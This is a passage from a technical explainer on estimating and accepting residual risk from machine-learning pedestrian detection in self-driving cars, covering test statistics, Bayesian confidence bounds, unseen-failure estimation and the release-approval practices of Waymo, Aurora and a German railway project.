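| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. The safety cage solved that problem but made misses at close range about 18 times as common. In the last row, the written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, but the test used a limit of 3%. SMIRK's result of 2.3% therefore passes the test but fails the written requirement.

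The safety cage added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved a single figure, a male construction worker. The training images showed three other adults, so the safety cage presumably treated the worker's appearance as an anomaly. This concentration is not visible in the average miss rate of 3.2%. On real roads, such a system might leave road workers with much less protection than other pedestrians.

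Misses also came in clusters. Within 80 metres, the detector alone missed about 0.14% of pedestrian images. If those misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more misses. In the tests, 0.13% did, roughly 70 times as many. The safety cage adds to the clustering by design, because once it rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it in later frames.

SMIRK's developers took the 93% figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted most of the others from earlier research, then checked in simulation that the main threshold was workable. They did not derive the limits from an acceptable rate of injury. If the robotaxi company used SMIRK's limit of 7% missed frames, the probability of missing a pedestrian in all ten frames would be about three in a trillion if misses were independent from frame to frame. If misses were fully correlated, it would be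 70 in 1,000, which is 70 times the allowance.

The developers also ran 25 simulated encounters in which the car would hit a pedestrian unless it braked. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all of them and prevented 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. In one, the car slowed from about 25 to 7 mph before the impact, but in the other it had barely slowed from 36 mph when it hit a running pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would leave this risk, because the car had too little room to stop.

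SMIRK's perception has other weaknesses. With the safety cage on, it missed 22% of pedestrians at the edge of the image, where they were only partly visible. The developers switched off the anomaly check within 10 metres because it was unreliable there, and they did not design the system to recognise people sitting or lying on the road. The simulation contained only what someone had put into it, so the tests covered few of the objects that might cause false detections on a real road. The developers consider the evidence sufficient for their narrow ODD but warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

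### Why benchmark accuracy is a poor measure

A benchmark score usually gives every labelled object the same weight, so a missed pedestrian on a distant pavement counts as much as one in the car's path. Ten misses spread over ten people also count as much as ten consecutive misses of one person, even though the scattered misses may injure nobody and the consecutive ones can be a critical miss.

Benchmarks can also make a detector look worse than it is. SMIRK's tests counted a detection as false if the predicted box overlapped too little with the true one. In some of these cases, the network had found a child almost 80 metres away but outlined the child badly, and braking would have been correct.

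A requirement weighted by hazard counts only dangerous errors and sets a stricter limit where an error does more harm. Suppose that 10,000 of the robotaxis' 100,000 critical encounters per 100 million miles happen at night in heavy rain, where half of all critical misses injure someone. In the other 90,000 encounters, one miss in 100 does. The company compares two detectors:

| Per 100 million miles | Detector A | Detector B |
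|---|---|---|
| Critical misses in ordinary conditions | 40 | 10 |
| Critical misses at night in heavy rain | 1 | 10 |
| All critical misses | 41 | 20 |
| Expected serious injuries | 0.9 | 5.1 |

Detector B misses half as many pedestrians as detector A and would score better overall, but it would injure more than five times as many people. Only detector A meets the company's limit of one injury.

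The company could divide that limit equally between the two conditions. In ordinary conditions, half an injury corresponds to 50 misses in 90,000 encounters, or 1 in 1,800. At night in heavy rain, it corresponds to 1 miss in 10,000. The second requirement might read: "When a pedestrian is in the car's path at night in heavy rain, the detector shall report them while the car can still stop, in all but 1 in 10,000 encounters." If no detector can meet that requirement, the company can improve the other safeguards, lower the car's speed, or exclude heavy rain at night from the ODD.

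Salay and colleagues call measures of this kind *risk-aware*. Engineers calculate a separate error rate for each combination of scenario and condition, using test frames that represent it, and count only the errors that could contribute to a crash. They must first identify the scenario and the condition. In ISCaP, any unlisted condition falls into the "nominal" category with ordinary driving, where a good average can hide it. Salay and colleagues propose separating out the unusual cases that remain in this category.

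## What can test results say about the failures nobody has seen?

Suppose the robotaxi company tests its detector on a set of critical encounters and the detector misses nobody. The true miss rate is probably still above zero, and the result only limits how high it could plausibly be.

### The rule of three

If the detector misses each pedestrian with probability p, and the encounters are independent, the probability of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)^n. By convention, engineers reject any value of p for which a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies

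(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three, and it means that after n independent trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event's probability is about 3/n. The Poisson formula for injuries per mile gives the same rule, with miles in place of trials.

| What the company counts | Limit | Clean record needed | Time for the fleet |
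|---|---|---|---|
| Serious pedestrian injuries | 1 per 100 million miles | 300 million miles | 6 years |
| Critical misses | 1 in 1,000 critical encounters | About 3,000 encounters, or 3 million miles | 22 days |

Counting misses is 100 times cheaper, but only because the allowance already assumes that other safeguards prevent injury after 99 critical misses in 100.

A 95% bound means that a fleet running exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing, not that there is a 95% probability that the rate is within the limit. Even a fleet well within the limit can often fail the test. A fleet with half the permitted injury rate would get through 300 million miles without an injury only 22% of the time, and a fleet would need about 1/28 of the permitted rate to have a 90% chance. The company could instead plan a test that allows one injury, but that would take about 474 million miles.

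### Mileage calculations and their limits

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND. It concluded that automated vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), RAND's method requires 275 million miles without a death to show that automated cars do at least as well. The rule of three gives the same figure.

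Kalra and Paddock estimated that the test fleets of the time would need tens or hundreds of years to drive the required distance. The example fleet would need five and a half years, but it can drive that far only after release, when pedestrians are already exposed to whatever risk remains. These miles therefore cannot support the decision to release it.

Software engineers had reached similar conclusions in the 1990s. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for ten billion hours between failures, so engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years to see one. The robotaxi limit is much easier to test. At 20 mph, 100 million miles take five million hours, so the limit allows events 2,000 times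 as often as the aircraft system would fail.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that an observer who knows only that a system has run for a long time without failure should give it even odds of running for as long again before it fails. On that reasoning, 300 million miles without an injury would justify only 50% confidence in another 300 million without one. They concluded that anyone who wants much more assurance than the test provides must begin with strong, well-founded beliefs about the system.

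### Why 3,000 clean encounters may prove little

The rule of three requires independent trials. Suppose the 3,000 encounters contain only 300 different situations, each recorded ten times as cars pass the same crossing in the same light. If the detector gives the same result on every repeat of a situation, the company has only 300 independent trials. The upper bound is then 1 in 100, ten times the allowance. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this dependence with two unknown probabilities, the chance that any given run fails and the chance that a run fails when the previous run did.

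Somebody also has to establish who was in the road, and people who label camera images may overlook the same dark figure that the detector overlooked. If they overlook half the pedestrians the detector misses, a record of no misses in 3,000 encounters supports a bound of only 1 in 500. Deciding whether an encounter was critical can be just as hard. If the car braked, reviewers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that such reconstructions depend on a model and may not settle the question. They assume in their own statistics that the labels are correct.

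Rare conditions cause the most serious problem. Suppose one critical encounter in 500 happens in freezing fog, where the detector always fails. The detector then misses two in every 1,000 critical encounters, twice the permitted rate, even if it is perfect in all other conditions. Over a year, the fleet would have 100 misses instead of the permitted 50.

A random sample of 3,000 encounters from the whole year would almost certainly reveal a failure in fog. It would contain six foggy encounters on average, and the chance of it containing none is about 0.25%. But the fleet collects its 3,000 encounters in 22 days. If the fog occurs only on three nights in January, a test in June will contain none of it, however many more miles the fleet drives that month.

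### Testing rare conditions on purpose

The company could stage encounters in fog instead of waiting for them. It then needs to know how common fog is, because a failure rate in staged tests is not a failure rate on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give the relation:

overall failure probability = sum over all scenario types of (share of real driving × failure probability in that type)

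They point out that even full coverage of a scenario list leaves the residual risk unknown, and they show that staged tests do not always find faults faster than ordinary driving. If a developer divides its tests equally among 100 scenario types, each type receives 1% of them. Fog makes up 0.2% of the robotaxis' encounters, so if it is on the list, it would be tested five times as often in staged tests as in driving. A situation that makes up 20% of encounters would be tested only a twentieth as often.

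Simulation can supply many rare conditions, but the results are useful only if the system fails about as often in the simulator as on the road. The same paper gives an invented example of how to check this. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The developer wants 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but these results give only 83%. Running 4,000 simulations raises the confidence to 91%, and the simulator passes only after the developer improves it.

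This check works because near misses are common. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, a sample of 500 road encounters has a 61% chance of containing no missed pedestrians, which leaves almost nothing to compare the simulator with. A tolerance of two percentage points would also be 20 times the robotaxi detector's allowed miss rate.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three uses only the test results, while Bayesian inference also uses what the company knew before the test. An assessor expresses that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. The updated distribution gives the probability that the failure rate is within the limit, which is what the person approving a release usually wants to know.

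The difficulty is choosing the prior. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes a common choice, the uniform prior, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After f failures in n trials, the estimated failure probability is (f + 1)/(n + 2), or about 1 in 3,000 after 3,000 encounters without a failure. This estimate is an average, not an upper bound. Zhao and colleagues (2020) object to choosing a complete distribution for convenience, because it adds assumptions nobody has justified. When the data contain few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the result.

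Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor only for beliefs that the evidence can support. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, gave an early formal treatment of a single claim by an expert. In the later study of automated vehicles, the assessor states two beliefs:

- With probability θ, the failure rate is no higher than ε, the developer's engineering goal.
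- The rate cannot be lower than some tiny floor, because even a car with perfect software can burst a tyre.

Infinitely many priors fit these two beliefs. The theorem finds the one that leaves the least confidence that the rate is within the required limit p, where p is higher than ε. This worst-case prior has only two possible rates, one at or below the goal with probability θ and one above it with probability 1 − θ. After n miles without a failure, the assessor's confidence is at least

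θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The worst case is a good system that only just meets the goal and a bad one that only just exceeds the limit, because these are the hardest to tell apart by failure-free driving.

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles and ε at a hundredth of that. With 90% prior confidence that the cars met the goal, 69 million miles without a death gave 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. With 10% prior confidence, the same result required 476 million miles. RAND's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

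The same formula applies to the robotaxis' limit of one serious injury per 100 million miles, with an engineering goal of one per 10 billion:

| Prior confidence that the fleet meets the goal | Injury-free miles needed for 95% confidence in the limit | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 519 million | 10 years |
| 50% | 297 million | 6 years |
| 90% | 75 million | 18 months |
| 95% | None | None |

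An assessor who starts out 95% sure that the system meets the stricter goal is already 95% sure that it meets the limit. For an assessor this confident, the safety case depends mainly on the evidence behind the prior.

### What the prior must rest on

Zhao and colleagues suggest taking evidence from simulated driving without failures, verification of the car's safety subsystems, and the record of similar systems. To use that record, an assessor would ask what fraction of the systems that passed the same checks proved free of safety faults after long use. This evidence has to be separate from the test miles, or the assessor will count it twice.

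Their example of 90% confidence assumes that simple safety channels without machine learning back up the learned parts. A channel that stops the car when a computer fails might be simple enough to verify by conventional means, but one that has to find the pedestrian the detector missed is itself a perception system and much harder to verify.

A development method's good track record also provides less support than it seems to. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n past uses, an observer who started with no opinion should expect the next use to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes in a row. For the robotaxi company, a success would be an earlier system that injured at most one pedestrian per 10 billion miles. By the rule of three, showing this for one system would take 30 billion miles without an injury.

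Where data are this scarce, assessors rely on expert judgement. Salako and Muhammad recommend eliciting it with formal methods, as American nuclear risk assessments have done. They also recommend repeating the calculation when experts can defend different values of θ. This makes the judgement easier to examine, but the table shows how much the result can depend on it. For a learned detector with no verified backup, a prior of 90% would be hard to defend, and at 50% the method saves almost no driving.

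### What one failure does

A single injury greatly increases the mileage needed to support the claim. Suppose the assessor has 90% prior confidence and sets the floor at one injury per million billion miles, the figure that the 2020 study uses for deaths. With one injury on record, the fleet would need about 1.7 billion miles to support the same claim, or 34 years of driving instead of 18 months. The assessor's beliefs allow that a good system could be almost perfect. Such a system would hardly ever injure anyone, so one injury is strong evidence that this system is not good. The assessor can reduce the extra mileage by justifying a higher floor.

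Confidence also depends on how detailed the records are. Salako and Muhammad analysed a safety monitor that can fail in two ways, by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a danger. Until the monitor fails, more detailed records make no difference. After one failure, an assessor who knows only that a failure happened can regain 95% confidence after enough further successes. An assessor with otherwise identical beliefs who knows which type of failure it was may never regain it, because they think a good monitor might almost never fail in that way.

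The vaguer record therefore leads to the more optimistic claim. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence for a minimum rate of each type of failure. The robotaxi company should at least record missed pedestrians separately from ghost braking, and keep enough sensor data for somebody to check which was which.

All of these calculations assume that neither the software nor the roads change. A changed system needs an extended form of the method.

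### Estimating unseen failures from the ones already found

Engineers can also use the failures they have seen to estimate the probability of new kinds. Suppose the fleet has 50,000 critical encounters in a year and 50 critical misses, which engineers trace to 30 causes. Ten causes account for three misses each, and the other 20 for one each. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next critical encounter will produce a miss from a cause nobody has seen. It divides the number of causes seen exactly once by the number of encounters, which gives 20/50,000, or 1 in 2,500.

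An encounter picked at random from the records would have been a surprise, given all the others, only if it was a miss whose cause appears nowhere else. This is true of 20 of the 50,000 encounters, which gives an estimate of how often unseen causes will produce a miss. At that rate, if the company fixed all 30 known causes perfectly, the unseen ones would still use up about 40% of the detector's allowance.

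*STADS* (2018) applies this method to software testing by treating each kind of program behaviour as a species. The method also works before anything has failed. A first failure would be a new species, so the probability of discovering any new species is an upper bound on the probability of a failure. Suppose engineers sort 3,000 clean encounters into kinds, and 60 kinds appear exactly once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is then about 2%. This is a far weaker bound on misses than the 1 in 1,000 from the rule of three, but it shows that the company's list of situations is still incomplete. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to project the discovery rate forward, which would help the company decide whether more testing is worthwhile.

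The answer depends on how finely engineers divide the cases. "Pedestrian at night" is one kind of encounter, but adding rain, umbrellas and parked vans splits it into dozens, many of which will appear only once. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) measured a related quantity, the share of operation that falls in states with fewer than five examples. They used motion data from wearable sensors and records of 275 hospital admissions. When they divided the data from two wearers by sensor tilt and movement intensity as well as activity, the number of states rose from 14 to 78, and the share of poorly covered states also rose. It reached about 95% under a still finer division.

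A model may handle a new combination well, so a figure of 95% is not a failure rate. The dataset is small and unrelated to driving, but the result shows that a developer can make coverage look good by defining situations broadly. An assessor should therefore ask for the estimate at several levels of detail.

### Heavy tails

The number of different causes matters as much as the overall failure rate. Koopman (2018) compares two cars that both meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. Each drives a billion miles, and its developer fixes every kind of surprise that appears:

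| | Few kinds of surprise | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Surprises almost disappear | 1.01 million |

Much of the second car's risk comes from a very large number of very rare events, a pattern called a heavy tail. Fixing about 1,000 problems makes this car only 1% safer. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving the car and fixing the failures that occur.

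A heavy tail makes fixing individual surprises ineffective, but it may still be possible to estimate how often new ones will appear. In the second case, about 990 kinds of surprise would have appeared exactly once. Dividing 990 by a billion miles gives one new surprise per 1.01 million miles, which matches Koopman's figure. A company that tracks the share of one-off causes could therefore find out that its repairs are achieving little.

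This use has mathematical support, within limits. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate the probability of unseen types accurately, relative to its true size, for every distribution. Good–Turing succeeds for heavy tails that roughly follow a power law. It fails for some thin tails, such as that of a geometric distribution, in which each type is a fixed fraction as common as the one before. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, 2018) shows that even under favourable assumptions the error can shrink slowly. For a tail in the middle of the range it studies, halving the error takes roughly 16 times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average. A developer who uses the estimate has to assume something about the shape of the tail, and must also sample the conditions in which the fleet will drive, because no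 one can estimate from summer data alone how many new types will appear in winter.

Ordinary software shows the same diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system between its 40th and 130th failures. Total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, because testing finds the frequent faults early and the rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli extrapolated one program's improvement over its first six bug fixes and estimated that reaching the aviation target would have taken 23 fixes, and that finding the last bug alone would have taken 340,000 years.

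### Uncertainty in the evidence and in the argument

These methods put numbers on doubt about the test results, but an assessor can also doubt whether the results support the claim. Burton (2023), in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, a talk based on a paper with Herd, separates the places where a safety argument can be uncertain:

| Source of doubt | Question about a pedestrian detector | Ways to reduce the doubt |
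|---|---|---|
| Context | Do people agree on what a pedestrian is, and on where and how pedestrians may appear? | Require the system to detect all obstacles, human or not; narrow the ODD |
| Inference | Has the developer addressed every cause of failure? | Systematic safety analysis with targeted experiments |
| Evidence | Do the tests represent real driving, and has the developer read the results correctly? | Statistical analysis and different kinds of tests |

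Burton considers the doubts about context and inference severe for this task. Developers may not know what they have left out of the description of pedestrians, and the causes of a network's errors are hard to separate. Developers also face what he calls a "specification paradox", because they lack a full specification but still need one to say when the result is safe. Testing with data from the same source as the training data does not resolve this, since both may omit the same people.

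Doubt about whether the test encounters are representative limits how much confidence testing can provide. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that they are representative and, if they are, would be 95% sure that the detector meets its allowance. If the assessor has no confidence in the claim otherwise, overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. More encounters from the same source could raise the 95% towards 100%, but overall confidence would never exceed 90%.

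Recent attempts to quantify these doubts mostly concern the evidence: how well a simulator matches the road, how much of the range of operating conditions the data cover, and how detailed the failure records are. Salako and Muhammad also assign a level of confidence to the assumption that trials are independent, and check how this affects the final claim. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chance that the developer's list of causes is incomplete. Burton concludes that the estimated and actual risk of any non-trivial system will differ, and that developers have to compensate with more conservative assurance methods or with safeguards elsewhere in the vehicle.

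## How do developers combine the evidence when they approve a release?

Before it releases new driving software, the robotaxi company will have a bound on the detector's miss rate, simulation results, a list of unfixed faults and the previous version's record on the road. No single item shows that the remaining risk is acceptable, so somebody has to weigh them together. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by nine Waymo employees, gives an unusually detailed account of how Waymo does this. It describes twelve acceptance criteria and the people who apply them.

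According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company repeats this review before it makes safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or changes vehicles, but it does not write a new safety case each time. Waymo claims in its safety case that its methods, if staff apply them consistently, will keep the risk of every release acceptable.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

| Group | Criteria | What Waymo reviews |
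|---|---|---|
| Analysis and verification | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Whether engineers have identified hazards, reduced the risks and tested each requirement |
| Driving behaviour | Collision avoidance testing; predicted collision risk; impeded progress; rules of the road; vulnerable road users; high severity assessment | How the car is likely to drive, compared with a human benchmark or a target |
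| Known faults and risks | Conservative severity estimates; risk management | How much harm each bug could plausibly do, and how staff are dealing with each remaining risk |
| Service | Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers on the road and act on them |

None of the twelve criteria is devoted to perception. A weak detector would show up in the component-level analysis under system safety or in how the car drives. Four of the criteria deal most directly with residual risk.

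Of the types of evidence, predicted collision risk is the most similar to the robotaxi company's limit of one injury per 100 million miles. Waymo estimates collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with an adjusted human rate. A new version has not driven enough miles for a direct count, so the estimate combines collisions and near misses from testing and past operation with simulations of how such events could have ended. Reviewers consider how confident they are in the difference from the human rate, whether the new version does worse than earlier ones, and how the car behaves in particular kinds of interaction. Continuous improvement therefore counts towards approval through measured comparisons between versions rather than promises of later gains.

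The high severity assessment concerns scenarios that could seriously injure or kill someone. Waymo checks how many of the foreseeable scenarios its tests cover and how the car performs in them. It also makes a qualitative judgement about scenarios nobody has identified (area 3 of ISO 21448). One indicator is how often engineers discover a new such scenario. A falling discovery rate is encouraging only if the search is as wide as before. Waymo prioritises improvements by how frequent the scenarios are, using a threshold it does not publish. If the remaining danger is spread across many rare scenarios (a heavy tail), hardly any of them would be common enough to pass such a threshold.

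Under the risk management criterion, staff compare how the car should behave with how it behaves on the road or in simulation. They rate each gap by likelihood and severity. Any risk that remains above "very low" after mitigation becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline. The criterion requires managers to review and approve each issue and staff to meet the deadlines, so a release can apparently go ahead with issues still open.

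Small risks can add up under this scheme. Suppose the robotaxi company defined "very low" as at most one serious pedestrian injury per 10 billion miles. A hundred separate risks at that level would together reach its limit of one per 100 million miles, and the company would escalate none of them. Waymo calibrates its risk levels to collision rates, but Favarò and colleagues do not describe a limit on the sum.

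Field safety is a programme of continuously searching for new dangers in the operating fleet, with the power to suspend all or part of the service. Before a release, reviewers can assess only whether the programme is working properly. The programme matters because reviews miss some faults, as Waymo's software recalls show.

### Why Waymo does not calculate one number

According to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet add up the risks from such varied sources in a fully quantitative way. The criteria produce different kinds of result, with no obvious way to convert one into another. The robotaxi company, for example, might have a predicted 0.6 injuries per 100 million miles, passes in 98% of high-severity scenarios, and four escalated issues. Some results also overlap. One weakness in detecting pedestrians could cause the failed scenarios, an escalated issue and part of the predicted injuries,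 so a simple sum would count it three times.

A weighted score would also let a good result make up for a bad one, so excellent compliance with speed limits could offset poor detection of pedestrians. Reviewers who use judgement instead can reject this trade-off or accept it, but an outsider cannot recalculate the result. At Waymo, no criterion formally takes precedence over the others, and a single failing indicator seldom decides whether a release is approved. However, single events have blocked a deployment or restricted one already under way.

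Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) put it more strictly in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Waymo's earlier account of its safety case, where they write that failure to meet the stated targets "will delay the approval process". Both descriptions can be true if reviewers investigate a missed target and then approve the release anyway. Neither paper reports how often that has happened.

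### Who sets the targets and who approves

Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation cycle. The order matters because people who had already seen the results could choose a target that the new version happens to meet. Three levels of staff take part, both in setting the targets and in the review that follows:

- Each method has an owner, a technical expert who recommends its targets, oversees the work, and writes a report on the release.
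- A steering committee of senior technical and management staff turns the recommendations into guidance on targets. At the review, it weighs the reports together and drafts a recommendation.
- The Safety Board approves the targets, with or without changes, and later decides whether to release the software and on what conditions.

New criteria start as background information and gain a formal role only after staff from several departments have assessed them. Reviewers also see measures outside the twelve criteria, such as a "hillclimbing report" on whether each software change has improved performance.

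One weakness is that the owner of a method recommends the target, oversees the measurement and reports the result. Waymo partly offsets this by having a separate team of safety experts write the safety case and another internal reviewer check it for bias. The 2023 account by Favarò and colleagues also describes a written format with columns for each argument's limitations and the alternatives the company rejected. These safeguards make it harder for one team to push a release through, but everyone involved works for the company that wants to release the product. Waymo (2025) does report that the certification firm TÜV SÜD has audited its safety case programme.

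### How the approval itself limits risk

The Safety Board can approve a release for limited use. Favarò and colleagues describe four controls on that use: the ODD, the speed of the rollout, the total mileage, and how that mileage is divided between cities.

Restricting the ODD keeps the car out of conditions where confidence is low. If the detector does badly in dense fog, the company can exclude dense fog from the ODD, as long as the car or its operators can recognise it in time.

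A gradual rollout can reveal a mistake in the company's predictions before it affects the whole fleet. Suppose the robotaxi company installs a new version on 200 of its 1,000 cars for five weeks, and those cars drive about a million miles. The company's allowance permits about one critical miss over that distance. If the new version misses pedestrians 20 times as often as allowed, there would be about 20 critical misses, a clear warning if staff notice them. The expected number of serious injuries would be 0.2, compared with ten if every car ran the faulty version for a year. A rollout in June would not reveal a fault that appears only in freezing fog.

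A mileage cap limits the number of injuries a fleet is expected to cause, but it doesn't make each mile safer. Suppose the true rate is two injuries per 100 million miles, twice the company's limit. With a cap of 10 million miles a year, the fleet would be expected to cause 0.2 injuries a year, but its injury rate would still exceed the limit. A cap is therefore a good way to limit harm while the rate is uncertain, but the company still needs evidence that the rate is acceptable.

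A company can divide mileage between cities to account for local differences. The same ODD may include moderate rain everywhere, but one city gets more of it. Changing how the mileage is divided can also improve a fleet's average without improving the car. Suppose the robotaxis expand to two cities, and the detector misses one critical encounter in 500 in the first and one in 2,000 in the second. If half the encounters are in each city, the overall rate is 1 in 800, which exceeds the allowance of 1 in 1,000. If only a fifth are in the first city, the rate is 1 in 1,250 and the fleet passes. A critical encounter in the first city is still just as dangerous for the pedestrian. To prevent this, the company would have to apply the allowance to each city separately.

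### What Waymo leaves out

Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets. They expect industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks. Without the targets, a reader can examine what Waymo assesses but not how strictly. A company could adopt all twelve criteria and still approve a dangerous car if its targets were too lenient.

The paper also leaves out the design process that precedes the review, and it states that the criteria are not sufficient to establish the absence of unreasonable risk. The criteria depend on tools, staff and management practices that the paper does not cover. Waymo proposes the criteria as a minimum set and warns other companies against copying them without this support.

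### Aurora closes claims one by one

Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, organises its evidence as a tree of claims. At the top of the framework that Aurora published is the claim that its vehicles "are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five claims support it:

| Principle | Claim |
|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation |
| Fail-safe | It is acceptably safe when something breaks |
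| Continuously improving | The company evaluates and resolves all identified safety issues that pose an unreasonable risk |
| Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events |
| Trustworthy | The company itself is trustworthy |

Aurora selects the relevant claims for each use. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 for driving with a human operator on board and almost 500 for driving without one. A team gathers evidence for each claim, and assessors decide whether the evidence is good enough to "close" the claim. The Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, can then approve, restrict or postpone the operation. Motional, another developer of automated vehicles, describes a similar board in its *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026).

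This structure makes gaps easy to see, since a claim without evidence stays open. It can also give a false sense of how much risk is left. At the end of October 2024, Aurora reported that its readiness measure for the route between Dallas and Houston was "97% closed". That figure measures progress through the work, and the last 3% could include the claims that are hardest to support and matter most for safety. Aurora had said it would not start driverless operation until the safety case was closed, and according to Autonomous Vehicle International, it closed the case before starting. The consultancy Edge Case has since reviewed the safety case.

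A closed safety case can still contain failed tests. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), when a requirement fails, staff identify the risk and then resolve it, mitigate it, or ask the Safety Review Board to accept it. Aurora thus treats known residual risk as a list of items that named people have accepted. Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* (2022) says that some risk will always remain.

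Aurora uses the four areas of ISO 21448 and calls area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, the core challenge. It searches for these scenarios through analysis, guided brainstorming, simulation and driving. But the claim under "continuously improving" covers only *identified* issues. Aurora could fully satisfy that claim while the detector still had an unidentified weakness, so the evidence for proficiency has to support the argument about area 3.

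The claims are deliberately worded loosely. Beuse and Lieu (2023) explain in *Assurance Through Safety Cases* that one claim requires the company to review "prevailing" standards without naming them, so that it can drop an outdated standard without rewriting the argument. This keeps the framework usable for years, but an assessor must find the actual threshold in the evidence supporting each claim.

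### A railway argument with its gaps marked

Engineers in safe.trAIn, a German research project, built an example safety case for a learned obstacle detector on a driverless regional train. They started with known ways AI can undermine safety. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) lists 22 such concerns, including wrong labels, unrepresentative data and a lack of robustness. The argument is that the system is safe if the developer has dealt with every concern on the list.

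To make a concern testable, the engineers break it into goals for the specific train and then set requirements, with thresholds where possible. For example, "lack of robustness" becomes a requirement about performance in fog or heavy rain. Experts have to choose some thresholds by judgement because it is often unclear how a concern affects the safety of the whole train. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that lists of concerns may be incomplete.

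The project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with four of the concerns:

- Synthetic images may differ from real ones in ways that matter. The engineers found no published method that settles this.
- The detector may be unreliable in unusual situations. The developer would need a way to find them in advance and a dependable way to recognise unfamiliar ones in service.
- The project did not address the different kinds of uncertainty in the model's output.
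- Operating conditions may drift away from the training data. Methods for detecting this exist, but the project had not applied them.

These gaps are close to the main concern of area 3. The engineers show an assessor where the residual risk is hardest to judge by naming the gaps, but they do not estimate its size. They dismissed one further concern, that the obstacles might change, because people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. That is reasonable for the human body, but less so for what people ride, wear or carry across the tracks.

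The acceptable failure rate is also in dispute. In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) report that safe.trAIn considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. The system could then fail in one of every 100 situations in which it has to detect an obstacle, ten times the robotaxi company's allowance. Targets are comparatively strict if they assume that a human driver makes one error per 1,000 hours. But a study of railway accidents would support a much weaker target, because it found that drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility.

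Thomas and Conrad do not expect a learned component to reach, by itself, the safety level that most critical railway applications require. They rely on the architecture around it to handle its remaining errors, using measures such as voting among different detectors, checks by conventional software, and comparisons with maps. The residual risk then depends on whether these parts fail in different situations.

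### When partial signals add up

*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes two ways evidence can support a claim. In a *complementary* argument, each piece covers a different part of the claim, so all of them must hold. In an *alternative* argument, each piece supports the whole claim independently, so one can make up for doubts about another. Waymo's criteria provide support in both ways. Cybersecurity and collision testing cover different dangers, while several of the behavioural criteria could each reveal that a car endangers pedestrians.

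With complementary evidence, small doubts about each part combine into a larger doubt about the whole, even when every part passes. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of twelve parts, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all twelve hold is 54%.

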